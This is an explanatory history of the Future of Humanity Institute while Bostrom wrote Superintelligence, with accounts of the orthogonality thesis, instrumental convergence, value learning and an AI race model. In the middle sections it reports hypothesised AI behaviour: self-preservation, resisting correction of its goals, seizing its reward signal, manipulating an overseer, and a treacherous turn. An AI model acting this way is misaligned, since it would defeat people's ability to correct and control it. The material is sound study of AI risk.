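# The Future of Humanity Institute while Nick Bostrom wrote Superintelligence, 2009 to 2014

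## How did one chapter on AI become a book?

*Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (Oxford University Press, 2014) is a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about what might happen if machines exceeded human intelligence in virtually every domain, and how people might survive it. Bostrom wrote it over roughly five years at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a small research group at the University of Oxford that he had founded in 2005 and directed. He originally planned a book on existential risk (the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential), with one chapter on AI.

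The fullest account of those years is *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), by Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist who worked at FHI from January 2006 until it closed. He calls it an oral history and warns that it "will not be unbiased, nor complete". *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025), a book chapter by a journalist, draws on interviews with Bostrom, Sandberg and other insiders. It also quotes Sandberg's report, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, also by Ough, tells much the same story in a magazine that receives money from Open Philanthropy, which was also FHI's biggest donor. These accounts are probably reliable on who worked at FHI and who funded it. Their dates rest partly on memories ten or fifteen years old and need checking against documents of the time.

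### A small institute with other things to do

FHI's founding money came from James Martin, a computing entrepreneur and futurist who gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, then the largest gift in the university's history. Most of it went elsewhere, and Ough writes that FHI's share was enough to fund a few people for three years. FHI's closing statement confirms the initial three-year term. Bostrom had heard of Martin's plans from Julian Savulescu, another Oxford philosopher, and had made his case to the university's development office. According to institute legend, Bostrom persuaded Martin at a dinner, but Bostrom told Ough that there was no single turning point.

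In its early years FHI was a handful of people in a shared office building. Sandberg counted only three salaried researchers besides the director. The volunteer-written Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* lists four research fellows who arrived in 2006 (Sandberg, Rebecca Roache, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Nicholas Shackel), so his count may be approximate, or may leave out someone paid from another source.

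Most of their early work concerned the ethics of human enhancement, which means using drugs, genetics or devices to raise human abilities above their normal level. One reason was money. FHI's first major project was ENHANCE, which ran from 2006 to 2008 with European Union funding. FHI and Oxford's Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics shared the part on cognitive enhancement. According to Sandberg, the researchers produced what the grant required and tried to protect some time for the questions they cared about more. Outside faculty members sat on the appointment panels, and staff felt that their papers had to make sense to ordinary academics. Bostrom and Sandberg also had a personal interest in enhancement. Bostrom had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and both men came out of the online transhumanist scene of the 1990s, whose members hoped to improve human biology radically.

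According to the Timelines Wiki, Bostrom named catastrophic risk at FHI's opening event as one of the institute's lines of work, alongside enhancement and better methods for studying very large questions. The institute held a conference on the subject in July 2008, and its conference website, *Global Catastrophic Risks*, describes catastrophic risk as one of four linked research programmes. An essay collection with the same title, which Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković, came out that year. It treated AI as one danger alongside asteroids, nuclear war and nanotechnology. A book on existential risk by Bostrom alone, with a chapter on AI, would have been an obvious next step.

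The Singularity Institute, a Californian non-profit co-founded by the self-taught AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, worked full-time on the dangers of advanced AI. The reference list of *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) dates its renaming as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to 30 January 2013. Bostrom sat on its advisory board, according to *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life*, a case study of his influence that the University of Oxford submitted to Britain's national research assessment.

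### The chapter outgrows its book

Bostrom had already been writing about machine intelligence for a decade. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists the papers "How Long Before Superintelligence?" from 1998 and "When Machines Outsmart Humans" from 2003. Sandberg writes that AI was among the risks that most worried people at FHI, but was not yet a core part of their academic research.

According to Sandberg, Bostrom began the book on existential risk in 2009 and soon found the AI chapter "getting out of hand". The risks from superintelligent systems, especially those that could improve themselves, involved far more than he had expected. The chapter became a long research project and then a book of its own.

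Ough puts the start later, in the early 2010s, as the long slump in AI research was easing. The earlier date is better, because Sandberg worked at FHI at the time and also reports that an early manuscript of *Superintelligence* circulated at an FHI conference in January 2011. If that is right, Bostrom had already started the larger book, seen one chapter outgrow it and turned that chapter into a manuscript by then. Ough seems to be describing when the institute as a whole changed direction, which did happen in the early 2010s.

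In 2009, when AI was supposed to be one chapter among several, it was also Bostrom's answer when the website Edge asked its contributors what would change everything. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay that shares its title with the later book, Bostrom (2009) wrote that human beings owe their dominant position to their brains, not to strong muscles or sharp teeth. The essay does not show that he was already planning a book on the subject.

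By 2010 the enhancement work was coming to an end. According to Sandberg, academic and public interest in enhancement remained strong, but its likely effects over the coming years had begun to look minor next to catastrophic risk and AI. Sandberg and some others continued the work, but the institute shifted its attention, and in 2011 and 2012 it hired two researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, specifically for AI safety.

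Bostrom's publication list fits this story reasonably well. Many of his publications from 2008 and 2009 are about human enhancement, including an edited volume, a long paper with Sandberg on cognitive enhancement, and chapters with titles like "Brain-Boosters" and "How to Enhance Human Beings". All three of his journal papers dated 2012 are about AI. Publication lags behind writing by a year or more, so the list is consistent with a turn to AI in about 2010, but it is not enough to fix the date. He also did not abandon enhancement completely, and published on selecting embryos for intelligence as late as 2014.

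People outside the institute were slow to notice the change. The University of Oxford's case study, which covers events up to at least April 2013, presents Bostrom as a scholar of existential risk in general and mentions artificial intelligence only in a list of dangers. This is partly because the case study was about past influence and the book was unfinished, but someone who knew FHI only from this document would not have guessed that its director was spending his time on AI.

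### The money

The Martin School, which Martin's gift had created at Oxford for interdisciplinary research, remained the main funder throughout. Sandberg puts its initial funding, with extensions, at £1.3 million for 2006 to 2012, which averages a little under £190,000 a year over seven years. In 2011 FHI secured another £1.2 million from the school for 2012 to 2014, through a programme on future technology, and a private donor added £225,000. Together these averaged £475,000 a year, about two and a half times the earlier rate.

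The comparison somewhat overstates the increase in funding. The two grants overlap in 2012, and Sandberg's breakdown of FHI's income up to 2016 (60% from the Martin School, 20% from the insurer Amlin, 20% from private donors) adds up to 100% without the European money behind ENHANCE, so the first figure understates FHI's early funding. Still, the book's main writing years were better funded than the years before them.

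The second grant's stated purpose was to study long-range technological change and its possible effects on society, so it was not for a book about AI either. Bostrom directed the resulting Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology from 2011 to 2014. Its best-known product was Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's estimate that 47% of jobs might be at risk from automation. The programme contributed directly to the book in at least one case. During the writing years, leading AI researchers received a letter inviting them to take part in a survey, with a promise that the results would go into Bostrom's forthcoming book and onto the programme's website. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Bostrom and Müller, 2025) reprints the letter. Amlin's £900,000, which arrived from 2013, was for a joint project on systemic risk in insurance and had little to do with AI.

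### Thirteen chapters, then fifteen

The survey letter already gives the book's final title and 2014 as its year of publication. There is little evidence of an earlier title. On 14 February 2012 Bostrom was due to speak at a Californian college under the heading "Superintelligence: The Machine Intelligence Revolution". Each entry in the schedule, Claremont McKenna College's *Marian Miner Cook Athenaeum* (2012), lists the speaker's posts and books first and the title of the talk last, as Bostrom's does, so the phrase is the title of his lecture rather than the book. A page from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, CSaP's *Professor Nick Bostrom*, which also carries a notice for an event in February 2012, says only that he is working on a book about the possibility of an intelligence explosion (a rapid rise in machine intelligence as machines help improve machines) and the risks that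 come with it.

The chapter titles are more informative. An Oxford University Press catalogue page gives a plan with 13 chapters, and the book is still "forthcoming" in its author note. The published book has 15, as the USI Library record shows. A third list, on the bookseller NHBS's page for *Superintelligence*, seems to come from a stage between the two, because it has all 15 chapters but several still have their old titles.

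| Oxford University Press, before publication | NHBS | Published book |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Past Developments and Present Capabilities | 1. Past Developments and Present Capabilities | 1. Past developments and present capabilities |
| 2. Roads to Superintelligence | 2. Roads to Superintelligence | 2. Paths to superintelligence |
| 3. Different Forms of Superintelligence | 3. Forms of Superintelligence | 3. Forms of superintelligence |
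| 4. Singularity Dynamics | 4. Singularity Dynamics | 4. The kinetics of an intelligence explosion |
| 5. Decisive Strategic Advantage? | 5. Decisive Strategic Advantage | 5. Decisive strategic advantage |
| 6. Intellectual Superpowers | 6. Intellectual Superpowers | 6. Cognitive superpowers |
| 7. The Superintelligent Will | 7. The Superintelligent Will | 7. The superintelligent will |
| – | 8. Is the Default Outcome Doom? | 8. Is the default outcome doom? |
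| 8. The Control Problem | 9. The Control Problem | 9. The control problem |
| 9. Achieving a Controlled Detonation | – | – |
| 10. Oracles, Genies, Sovereigns, and Tools | 10. Oracles, Genies, Sovereigns, Tools | 10. Oracles, genies, sovereigns, tools |
| – | 11. Multipolar Scenarios | 11. Multipolar scenarios |
| 11. Acquiring Values | 12. Acquiring Values | 12. Acquiring values |
| 12. Design Choices | 13. Design Choices | 13. Choosing the criteria for choosing |
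| – | 14. The Strategic Picture | 14. The strategic picture |
| 13. What is to Be Done? | 15. Nut-Cutting Time | 15. Crunch time |

None of these web pages gives a date for its list. The author's note on the publisher's page mentions the future-technology programme, so the note dates from 2011 or later, but the list beside it might be older. The bookseller's page, for example, has praise from after publication next to chapter titles that the book no longer had.

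The earliest list already contained the main steps of the argument. It starts with how superintelligence might arrive, how fast the change would be, and whether one project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the world. It then covers what goals such a machine would have and the control problem, which is how its makers could ensure that it does what they intend. Seven of the 13 titles appeared in print unchanged or nearly so, and two more changed by a single word.

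The longer plan added the chapters "Is the default outcome doom?", "Multipolar scenarios" and "The strategic picture". "Multipolar scenarios" is about a world in which many superintelligent agents share power instead of one machine taking control, and "The strategic picture" is about which technologies it would be better to hasten or delay. These additions suggest that Bostrom first planned a book about a single dominant AI and widened it later. The publisher's descriptions give this some support. The early one is a short argument that whatever has superior brains will shape the future. The one on the bookseller's page also mentions Malthusian economics, dystopian evolution and "differential technological development", which are subjects of the new chapters 11 and 14.

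But the contents may have changed less than the chapter titles did. Material on a world of many AIs could have been in "Decisive Strategic Advantage?", since the question mark allows for the answer no, and "What is to Be Done?" may have contained much of what became "The strategic picture". "Achieving a Controlled Detonation" disappeared as a chapter, yet the Oxford Martin School (2014) still asked in its announcement of the book how humanity could achieve "a controlled detonation". "Singularity Dynamics" seems only to have been renamed. In the contents pages scanned at Obalkyknih.cz, a Czech site that collects such scans, the chapter in that position opens with the timing and speed of the takeoff, as one would expect under the old title too. Only a draft could show how much Bostrom rewrote. The 2009 essay's comparison of brains with muscles and teeth barely changed. It opens the early catalogue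 description and remains in the later one, with claws in place of teeth.

*Superintelligence* came out in Britain on 3 July 2014 and in the United States on 1 September, according to the book's Wikipedia article. FHI grew to around 40 staff in the years before the pandemic. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze its hiring and fundraising in 2020, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

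## What did Bostrom's colleagues work out alongside the book?

While Bostrom was writing, some of FHI's researchers met as a study group on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to handle the broad range of tasks that humans can. Sandberg's account of the book's origins says in a single sentence that the group discussed the work in progress and that research papers on related questions came out of it. The papers' acknowledgements show some of the help colleagues gave each other. Bostrom thanked Stuart Armstrong, Sandberg and others for comments on a 2012 paper that became chapter 7. Armstrong then wrote a longer defence of one of that paper's two claims, and thanked Bostrom, Sandberg and Daniel Dewey for their help.

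Several of the papers cover subjects that also appear in the book. The institute's website lists a 2012 paper by Bostrom and Carl Shulman about what human evolution implies for the difficulty of building AI. Chapter 2 has a box on what it would take to repeat evolution. Shulman also commented on the book in detail. In the same year, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom published a paper on the safety of an AI that only answers questions, which chapter 10 also discusses.

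### Two new posts

Armstrong, the first of FHI's two AI safety hires, took a doctorate in mathematics at Oxford in 2006, specialised in geometry at an institute in Vienna, and moved in 2008 to a company called InhibOx to work on computational biochemistry. These details come from *Models of AI Safety*, a University of Saskatchewan notice for a talk. The notice and Sandberg both date his start at FHI to 2011, so he was most likely an outside contributor when he wrote a report that FHI issued in 2010.

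Dewey held the Alexander Tamas Research Fellowship on "Machine Superintelligence and the Future of AI". *Oxford – Postdoc Research Fellowship* (2012), an advertisement that Sandberg forwarded to a transhumanist mailing list that January, offered the post for three years at a salary of £29,099 to £39,107, with a deadline of 27 February. Applicants could come from computer science, mathematics or philosophy, and the job did not involve building AI applications. The author note to an article by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark gives Dewey exactly this title. (Armstrong's Tamas fellowship was in "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning".) Dewey's slides for a talk in May 2014, *What could we do about intelligence explosion?*, still carry an Oxford email address, so he was at FHI for roughly the last two years of work on the book.

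### Smart machines with strange goals

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom defended two claims about what a superintelligent machine would want. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals would still pursue similar intermediate goals. Chapter 7 of *Superintelligence* keeps the paper's title and both theses, and often reuses its sentences.

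Orthogonality depends on a narrow definition of intelligence, which Bostrom uses to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A search for good plans can serve any end, so a very capable machine could have no goal except counting the grains of sand on a beach or calculating digits of pi. Bostrom thought that such a machine would be easier to build than one with human values, because programmers can easily write code that counts digits but don't know how to write code that measures justice. In the book, but not the paper, he also worries that programmers who mainly want to get an AI working would tend to choose this kind of goal.

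He allowed some exceptions. A very simple system may have no room for complicated goals, and a machine that urgently wanted to be stupid, and could modify itself, might not stay intelligent for long. He also warned in a footnote that the thesis is about what is logically possible, not how easy it would be to give a machine a particular goal.

The machine that calculates pi illustrates the argument for instrumental convergence. It will calculate more digits if it continues to exist, if nobody changes its goal, and if it becomes more intelligent. Better technology and more matter and energy to turn into computers would help too. These things would also help with a huge range of other goals. Bostrom therefore listed five things that a superintelligence would probably seek whatever its final goal: self-preservation, "goal-content integrity" (keeping its present final goals), cognitive enhancement,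 technological perfection and resources.

Bostrom credited the basic idea to two 2008 papers by Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher who had written about "basic AI drives". Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He pointed out that most people have good reason to fill in tax returns but no drive to do it.

A modest goal does not obviously remove the problem. One of Bostrom's examples is an agent whose goal is to make just 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could spend further resources checking that there really are 32, and then checking again. Each check is worth less than the last, but an agent that maximises expected value will keep checking as long as no other action has a higher expected value.

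Bostrom qualified each of the five. For instance, an agent might change its own final goals to make itself a more trustworthy partner, or decide that some knowledge is not worth acquiring. He said that rival superintelligences would complicate the analysis in ways nobody yet fully understood. He also noted that we could predict that a machine would seek resources without knowing how it would get them.

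The paper ends with the example of a machine that helps people because doing so currently lets it calculate more digits of pi. Bostrom wrote that if the machine came to expect more digits from destroying humanity, its behaviour would "instantly take a sinister turn". Chapter 8 of the book has a section called "The treacherous turn".

### Wouldn't it work out what is right?

The strongest objection to orthogonality is that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover moral truths, and that anyone who properly understands such truths is moved to act on them. On this view, a superintelligence would not turn the world into paperclips, because it would be intelligent enough to see that doing so was a mistake.

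One possible answer comes from David Hume, who held that beliefs alone never motivate action and that some desire is always necessary. If Hume was right, a machine could know every moral fact and have no desire to act on it. But Bostrom did not want the thesis to depend on Hume, so he offered several ways it could be true even if Hume was wrong. The machine might have some other desire strong enough to override its moral beliefs. It might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring the beliefs that motivate. Or its design might be so alien that it has nothing much like beliefs and desires. Bostrom did not object to calling such a machine less than fully *rational*, since it could still be very good at getting what it wants.

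This is a good answer to the claim that an immoral superintelligence is impossible, but it leaves open whether anyone could build a superintelligence with an arbitrary goal. Armstrong took up that question. In an online draft of *General purpose intelligence*, he wrote that he was mainly addressing philosophers, and that the paper would succeed if it forced people to argue for the view that intelligent machines will become moral instead of assuming it.

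Armstrong, in the published *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), began by conceding that the orthogonality thesis "taken literally, is false". Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence, like wanting to be much less efficient, and others are so complicated that no agent could function while consulting them. With those set aside, he argued in three steps:

- Highly intelligent agents with almost any goal can exist. His starting point is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximises whatever reward signal it receives. AIXI itself is impossible to compute, but one can imagine asking such an agent to design a machine that could run in the real world and would serve the same goal. To deny that such a machine can exist is to hold that no training, no evolutionary pressure and no society with a million years to work on it could ever produce one.
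- If people can build human-level AI, they can build it with a very wide range of goals. Human goals already run from those of saints to those of serial killers, and an AI could probably have any of them. Designers could also go further, for example by pairing a capable AI with a simple program that punishes it whenever it neglects some arbitrary task.
- The range stays wide for superintelligent AI. Suppose that machines tended to converge on one morality as they improved. A designer with some other goal would have every reason to prevent this, and so would a machine improving itself. Those who believe in convergence have to say that every such attempt would fail, even when the designer saw the problem coming.

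Most of the disagreement should be about the third step, as Armstrong recognised. He claimed only to have made the thesis more likely for machines that people could build, not to have proved it, and he admitted that his argument works less well against the weaker claim that *some* goals are out of reach. Optimists often miss another of his points, which seems right. If designers turn out to be bad at giving machines the goals they intend, that is no evidence that machines will converge on morality. The machines might just as easily end up with a much wider variety of goals than anyone intended.

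Armstrong referred readers to Bostrom's unfinished book for the idea that a self-improving machine would protect its goals. He gave its subtitle as "Groundwork to a Strategic Analysis of the Machine Intelligence Revolution", which was later dropped. This looks like the working title, and the heading of Bostrom's February 2012 lecture was probably a short form of it.

Vincent Müller, who worked at FHI while Bostrom was writing the book, later made a more careful version of this objection with Cannon (Müller and Cannon 2021). They argued that the case for existential risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. When people say that AI will surpass human intelligence, they mean general intelligence, the kind humans have, but when they say that intelligence is compatible with any goal, they mean only instrumental intelligence. Part of their case, the philosopher Leonard Dung explains in *Is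 Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, is that even humans can ask whether their goals are reasonable, so one might expect a superintelligence to do this too.

A defender of Bostrom can reply that being able to evaluate a goal is different from being moved to drop it. A machine might correctly conclude that paperclips are worthless and go on making them. This reply assumes that the machine's final goals are stable and override everything else. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a blog post by the philosopher John Danaher, identifies the same assumption behind Bostrom's own replies, and notes that Bostrom needs only the possibility of such a machine. That seems enough for the orthogonality thesis, which is a claim about possibility, but showing that a superintelligence would probably be dangerous also requires some view about which goals AI developers are likely to produce and how stable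 those goals would be.

### Learning the goal instead of writing it down

If an AI does not acquire good goals just by being intelligent, someone has to give it those goals. Bostrom's 2012 paper mentions this problem only in a footnote that cites Dewey's *Learning what to value* (2011) and a paper by Yudkowsky. Dewey presented his six-page paper at an AGI conference in California in August 2011, before he joined FHI.

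Dewey started from reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns to act so as to maximise a reward signal. The trouble is that the machine's goal is then the reward, and not whatever the designers meant the reward to stand for. A machine that was intelligent enough to take control of the signal would have good reason to do so. His alternative was an agent that is uncertain about what it should value and treats this as something to find out. At each step $k$ it chooses the action

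$$y_k=\arg\max_{y_k}\sum_{x_k\,yx_{k+1:m}}P_1(yx_{\le m}\mid yx_{<k}\,y_k)\sum_U U(yx_{\le m})\,P_2(U\mid yx_{\le m})$$

Here $y$ stands for actions and $x$ for observations, and $yx_{\le m}$ is a complete history of both up to the agent's last step, $m$. Each $U$ is a candidate value function, which scores every such history. $P_2$ is the probability that a candidate is the right one, given the history, so the inner sum is the history's average score over all the candidates. $P_1$ is the probability that the history will happen if the agent takes the action. The agent picks the action with the highest expected score.

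Suppose an AI has to clear out someone's attic and has two hypotheses about what the owner values. There is a 0.6 probability that the owner mostly wants the space, and a 0.4 probability that the owner mostly wants to keep old letters and photographs. Action A, throwing everything away, scores 10 in the first case and 0 in the second. Action B, boxing up the letters and photographs and throwing away the rest, scores 6 in the first case and 7 in the second.

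$$A: 0.6\times10+0.4\times0=6.0\qquad B: 0.6\times6+0.4\times7=6.4$$

So the AI boxes up the papers, although it thinks the owner probably just wants the space. If a remark from the owner raised the first probability to 0.8, A would score 8.0 and B 6.2, so the AI would throw everything away. The AI switches from B to A when that probability passes 7/11, or about 0.64.

The AI also has a reason to ask the owner first. If the answer would settle the matter, the AI can expect 10 with probability 0.6 and 7 with probability 0.4, an average of 8.8. This is 2.4 more than it can expect from acting at once, so asking is worthwhile if doing so reduces the expected value by less than that. The answer changes the AI's estimate of what its final goal requires, but not the goal itself. Goal-content integrity gives an agent with a fixed, mistaken goal reason to resist correction, whereas a value learner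 has reason to welcome evidence.

The outcome then depends on $P_2$, the rule for what counts as evidence about values, which the designers still have to supply. If the rule treated anything the owner said as decisive, the AI could do even better by talking the owner into wanting an empty attic, for a score of 10. The formula also doesn't determine how large one candidate's scores should be compared with another's. If the scores for wanting space were all doubled, A would win by 12 to 10 with the original probabilities. Dewey's proposal seems to replace the problem of writing down human values with one that is only somewhat easier.

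Bostrom evidently thought value learning promising. He gives it about nine pages of chapter 12, more than any other method there, and sets out the mathematics in Box 10, "Formalizing value learning". *Superintelligence 21*, an online reading group's guide to those pages, calls Dewey's paper the main work on the subject in AI safety.

### Racing to be first

Knowing how to build a safe AI would not help much if its builders were in too much of a hurry. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman made a simple mathematical model of this situation in *Racing to the Precipice*, an FHI technical report published in October 2013.

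In the model, $n$ teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest $c-s$ wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI then works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and $1-e$ if another team's AI works, where $e$ is "enmity". At $e=0$ a team does not mind who wins, and at $e=1$ it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

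The authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team could gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of a rival is worth $se$. But it would have won anyway with probability $1/n$, and in that case it has added $\varepsilon$ to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

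$$s=\frac{\mu}{en}$$

or at complete safety, if this comes to more than 1. With two teams, $e=1$ and $\mu=1$, both choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the strongest team always wins, but how careful it can be depends on its lead over the second-place team, $\Delta$. It chooses $s=\Delta/e$, which is just low enough that the runner-up would not gain by cutting its own precautions to overtake. When the lead is small, the leader takes hardly any precautions. In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability, and weak teams take the largest risks.

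With $\mu=1$, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk. More teams usually increase it, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. At $\mu=4$ and $e=0.5$, for example, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five, because a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

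Surprisingly, the outcome is safest when no team knows how capable it or its rivals are, because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take risks. This does not imply that AI projects should keep everything secret. At the lower level of enmity in the table, it is safer for every team to know everything than for each to know only about itself. Armstrong and colleagues pointed out that secrecy can also hinder the trust teams would need to agree on precautions. Their more practical suggestions were to build trust, merge projects and favour technical approaches in which cutting corners gains little.

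The percentages depend on $\mu$ and $e$, which nobody has measured for real AI developers, so they should not be read as forecasts. The paper lists several simplifications. Every team has the same enmity towards every other, nobody has partial or unreliable information about capabilities, and the teams go straight to the equilibrium instead of reacting to each other over time. The model also has no regulator, and teams cannot increase safety by spending money instead of slowing down. Perhaps most importantly, each team considers only its own payoff and ignores the harm a disaster would do to everyone outside the race.

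The model appears in the book as Box 13, "A risk-race to the bottom", in chapter 14, just before Bostrom discusses the benefits of collaboration. The earliest plan of the book doesn't include that chapter, and a report from October 2013 is consistent with the chapter being a late addition, although the three authors may have worked out the model well before they published it. A journal version, *Racing to the precipice*, came out in *AI & Society* in 2016.

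## Who read the drafts, and what came from the Singularity Institute?

The early manuscript that Sandberg mentions went to people attending FHI's January 2011 conference, and he cites the institute's own web page about the event. Some people in California also knew parts of the text early. A history of ideas about AI risk, probably written in 2012 by Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, uses the term "perverse instantiation" and credits it to Bostrom's forthcoming book. (The term means satisfying the letter of a goal in a way that its author never wanted.)

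No copy of the 2011 manuscript seems to be public, nor do any letters from readers or marked-up drafts. The best evidence about who helped is what Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence*, though he said there that the influences were "too many to fully document". He added that ideas had also gone the other way, from his unfinished book into the wider discussion.

### The acknowledgments

Bostrom thanked 60 people for discussions, 11 for "especially detailed comments", six for advice or research help and 11 for help preparing the manuscript. Several people appear more than once.

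| | Discussions | Detailed comments | Advice or research help | Preparing the manuscript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | yes | – | – | – |
| Carl Shulman | yes | yes | – | – |
| Luke Muehlhauser | – | yes | – | – |
| Daniel Dewey, Anders Sandberg | yes | yes | yes | – |
| Stuart Armstrong | yes | – | yes | – |
| Malo Bourgon, Alex Vermeer | – | – | – | yes |

The list of 60 includes the philosophers Derek Parfit and Peter Singer, two founders of the AI company DeepMind, and the chess champion Garry Kasparov. The people on it could have argued with Bostrom for years or had just a few good conversations with him. Yudkowsky appears only on this list. Taken literally, this suggests that he talked with Bostrom a good deal but did not send him many pages of notes on the manuscript.

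At least three of the 11 detailed commenters had links to the Singularity Institute. Muehlhauser was its executive director, Shulman did research there before working at FHI, and Nick Hay had worked with Yudkowsky on technical problems in the mid-2000s. Bourgon and Vermeer appear to have worked for MIRI, so the institute may have contributed staff time to the book as well as ideas.

Bostrom thanked Muehlhauser for his comments, but without a draft we can't tell whether they reshaped a chapter or only corrected small errors.

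Muehlhauser apparently also wrote an online comment, in about March 2012, on how the two institutes worked together. According to the comment, Shulman had just spent two weeks in Oxford, working on strategy with FHI researchers almost every day. The writer added that the two groups and a few others had spent thousands of hours in conversation, and that much of both institutes' strategy work from the previous five years was going into Bostrom's book. The writer was answering someone who wondered why there was so little public discussion of strategy, and so had a reason to stress how much was happening in private. But the book was still two years from publication, so the writer could not have been trying to claim credit for its success.

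Some of this strategy work is easy to match with the book. In 2011 the Singularity Institute held a workshop on whether to speed up research on whole brain emulation, which means running a mind on a computer by copying the functional structure of a brain. The participants tentatively decided against this, mainly because faster research would probably bring superintelligence sooner. Bostrom takes up the same question in chapter 14. But FHI had already held its own workshop on emulation in 2007, and Sandberg and Bostrom published a technical roadmap the following year.

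### Shulman on evolution and embryos

Shulman's contributions are easier to trace than Muehlhauser's, partly because Bostrom credits him in the endnotes. In a note to chapter 9, on controlling an AI with encrypted reward tokens, Bostrom writes, "I owe this idea to Carl Shulman". In a note to chapter 11, he gives Shulman's warning to anyone who hopes to live out a natural life beside a society of digital minds. If events in that society happen a thousand times faster, 50 years for a human is 50,000 years of digital politics. Even a 0.01% risk of a catastrophic war in each of those years would add up to about a 99% chance of one.

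Shulman and Bostrom's paper on evolution is about a common argument that AI is feasible. The argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to do it too, if necessary by simulating evolution on a fast enough computer. In Box 3 of the book, Bostrom estimates how fast that computer would have to be.

There are about $10^{19}$ insects in the world. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, $10^5$, there would be $10^{24}$ insect neurons, and Bostrom allows $10^{25}$ to cover other animals. A very simple model of a neuron needs about 1,000 calculations per second. The most detailed models need about $10^{10}$, while models that treat groups of neurons together might need as little as one per neuron. To simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, the simulation would also have to run a billion times faster than nature. Bostrom estimates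 that this would take between $10^{31}$ and $10^{44}$ calculations per second. The fastest supercomputer in September 2013 could do about $3.4\times10^{16}$.

The lower figure looks like a slip, because these inputs give $10^{25}\times10^{9}\times1=10^{34}$, but the difference matters little. Natural selection wastes a lot of effort on things other than intelligence, such as competition between parasites and immune systems, and engineers could avoid much of this waste. Bostrom thought the saving might be five orders of magnitude or twenty-five.

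A deeper problem is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only some situations contain observers. Everyone who asks how intelligence evolved lives on a planet where it did, however unlikely that was. Suppose intelligence takes so much luck that it appears on only one in $10^{30}$ of the planets with simple replicating life. The inhabitants of that planet would see what we see, but an engineer trying to repeat evolution might need $10^{30}$ attempts. So the estimate in Box 3 could be far too low.

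Bostrom thought that convergent evolution, in which similar traits evolve separately in different lineages, could partly get around this problem. Observers must have intelligent ancestors, but their planet doesn't also need intelligent octopuses. Still, he concluded that we can learn little from evolution about how hard AI is or when it will arrive. Bostrom had been writing about observation selection effects since at least 2002, so we can't simply attribute this part of the paper to Shulman.

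The two men also published a joint paper in 2014 on choosing embryos for intelligence, which is the subject of Table 5 in *Superintelligence*. The table assumes that scientists know all the common genetic variants that matter and can add up their effects. Choosing the best of two embryos would then raise IQ by 4.2 points on average, the best of 10 by 11.5, the best of 100 by 18.8 and the best of 1,000 by 24.3. These figures match the formula

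$$\text{expected gain}=7.5\times E[\max(Z_1,\dots,Z_n)]$$

where $n$ is the number of embryos and each $Z$ is a random draw from a standard bell curve. The 7.5 is the standard deviation, in IQ points, of the genetic differences between one couple's embryos. The expected maximum is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for 10 and 2.51 for 100, so testing more embryos soon stops helping much.

Repeating the selection over several generations would gain much more, up to 130 points from choosing the best one in 10 for ten generations. This would normally take centuries, but a generation might take six months or less if scientists could turn stem cells from the chosen embryos into sperm and eggs. The children would still need about twenty years to grow up, which is one of Bostrom's reasons for expecting very fast changes to come from machines.

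As this work shows, the book also drew on FHI's early research on enhancement. It is unclear from the authors' names which of them did the calculations.

### Yudkowsky on what an AI should want

Yudkowsky's largest credited contribution is coherent extrapolated volition, his proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought further. It addresses the risk that programmers who can give an AI any goal they like might choose badly, and that a powerful AI could make their mistake permanent. Bostrom points out that people a few centuries ago enjoyed watching torture, and that we probably make serious moral errors of our own.

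Bostrom quotes Yudkowsky's definition, calls it "rather poetic" and goes through it phrase by phrase. The AI should act only where it can predict our idealised wishes with some confidence, and where different people's wishes broadly agree. It should need less agreement to prevent a particular outcome than to steer the world towards one. It should also take into account people's wishes about their own wishes, such as an alcoholic's wish not to want a drink.

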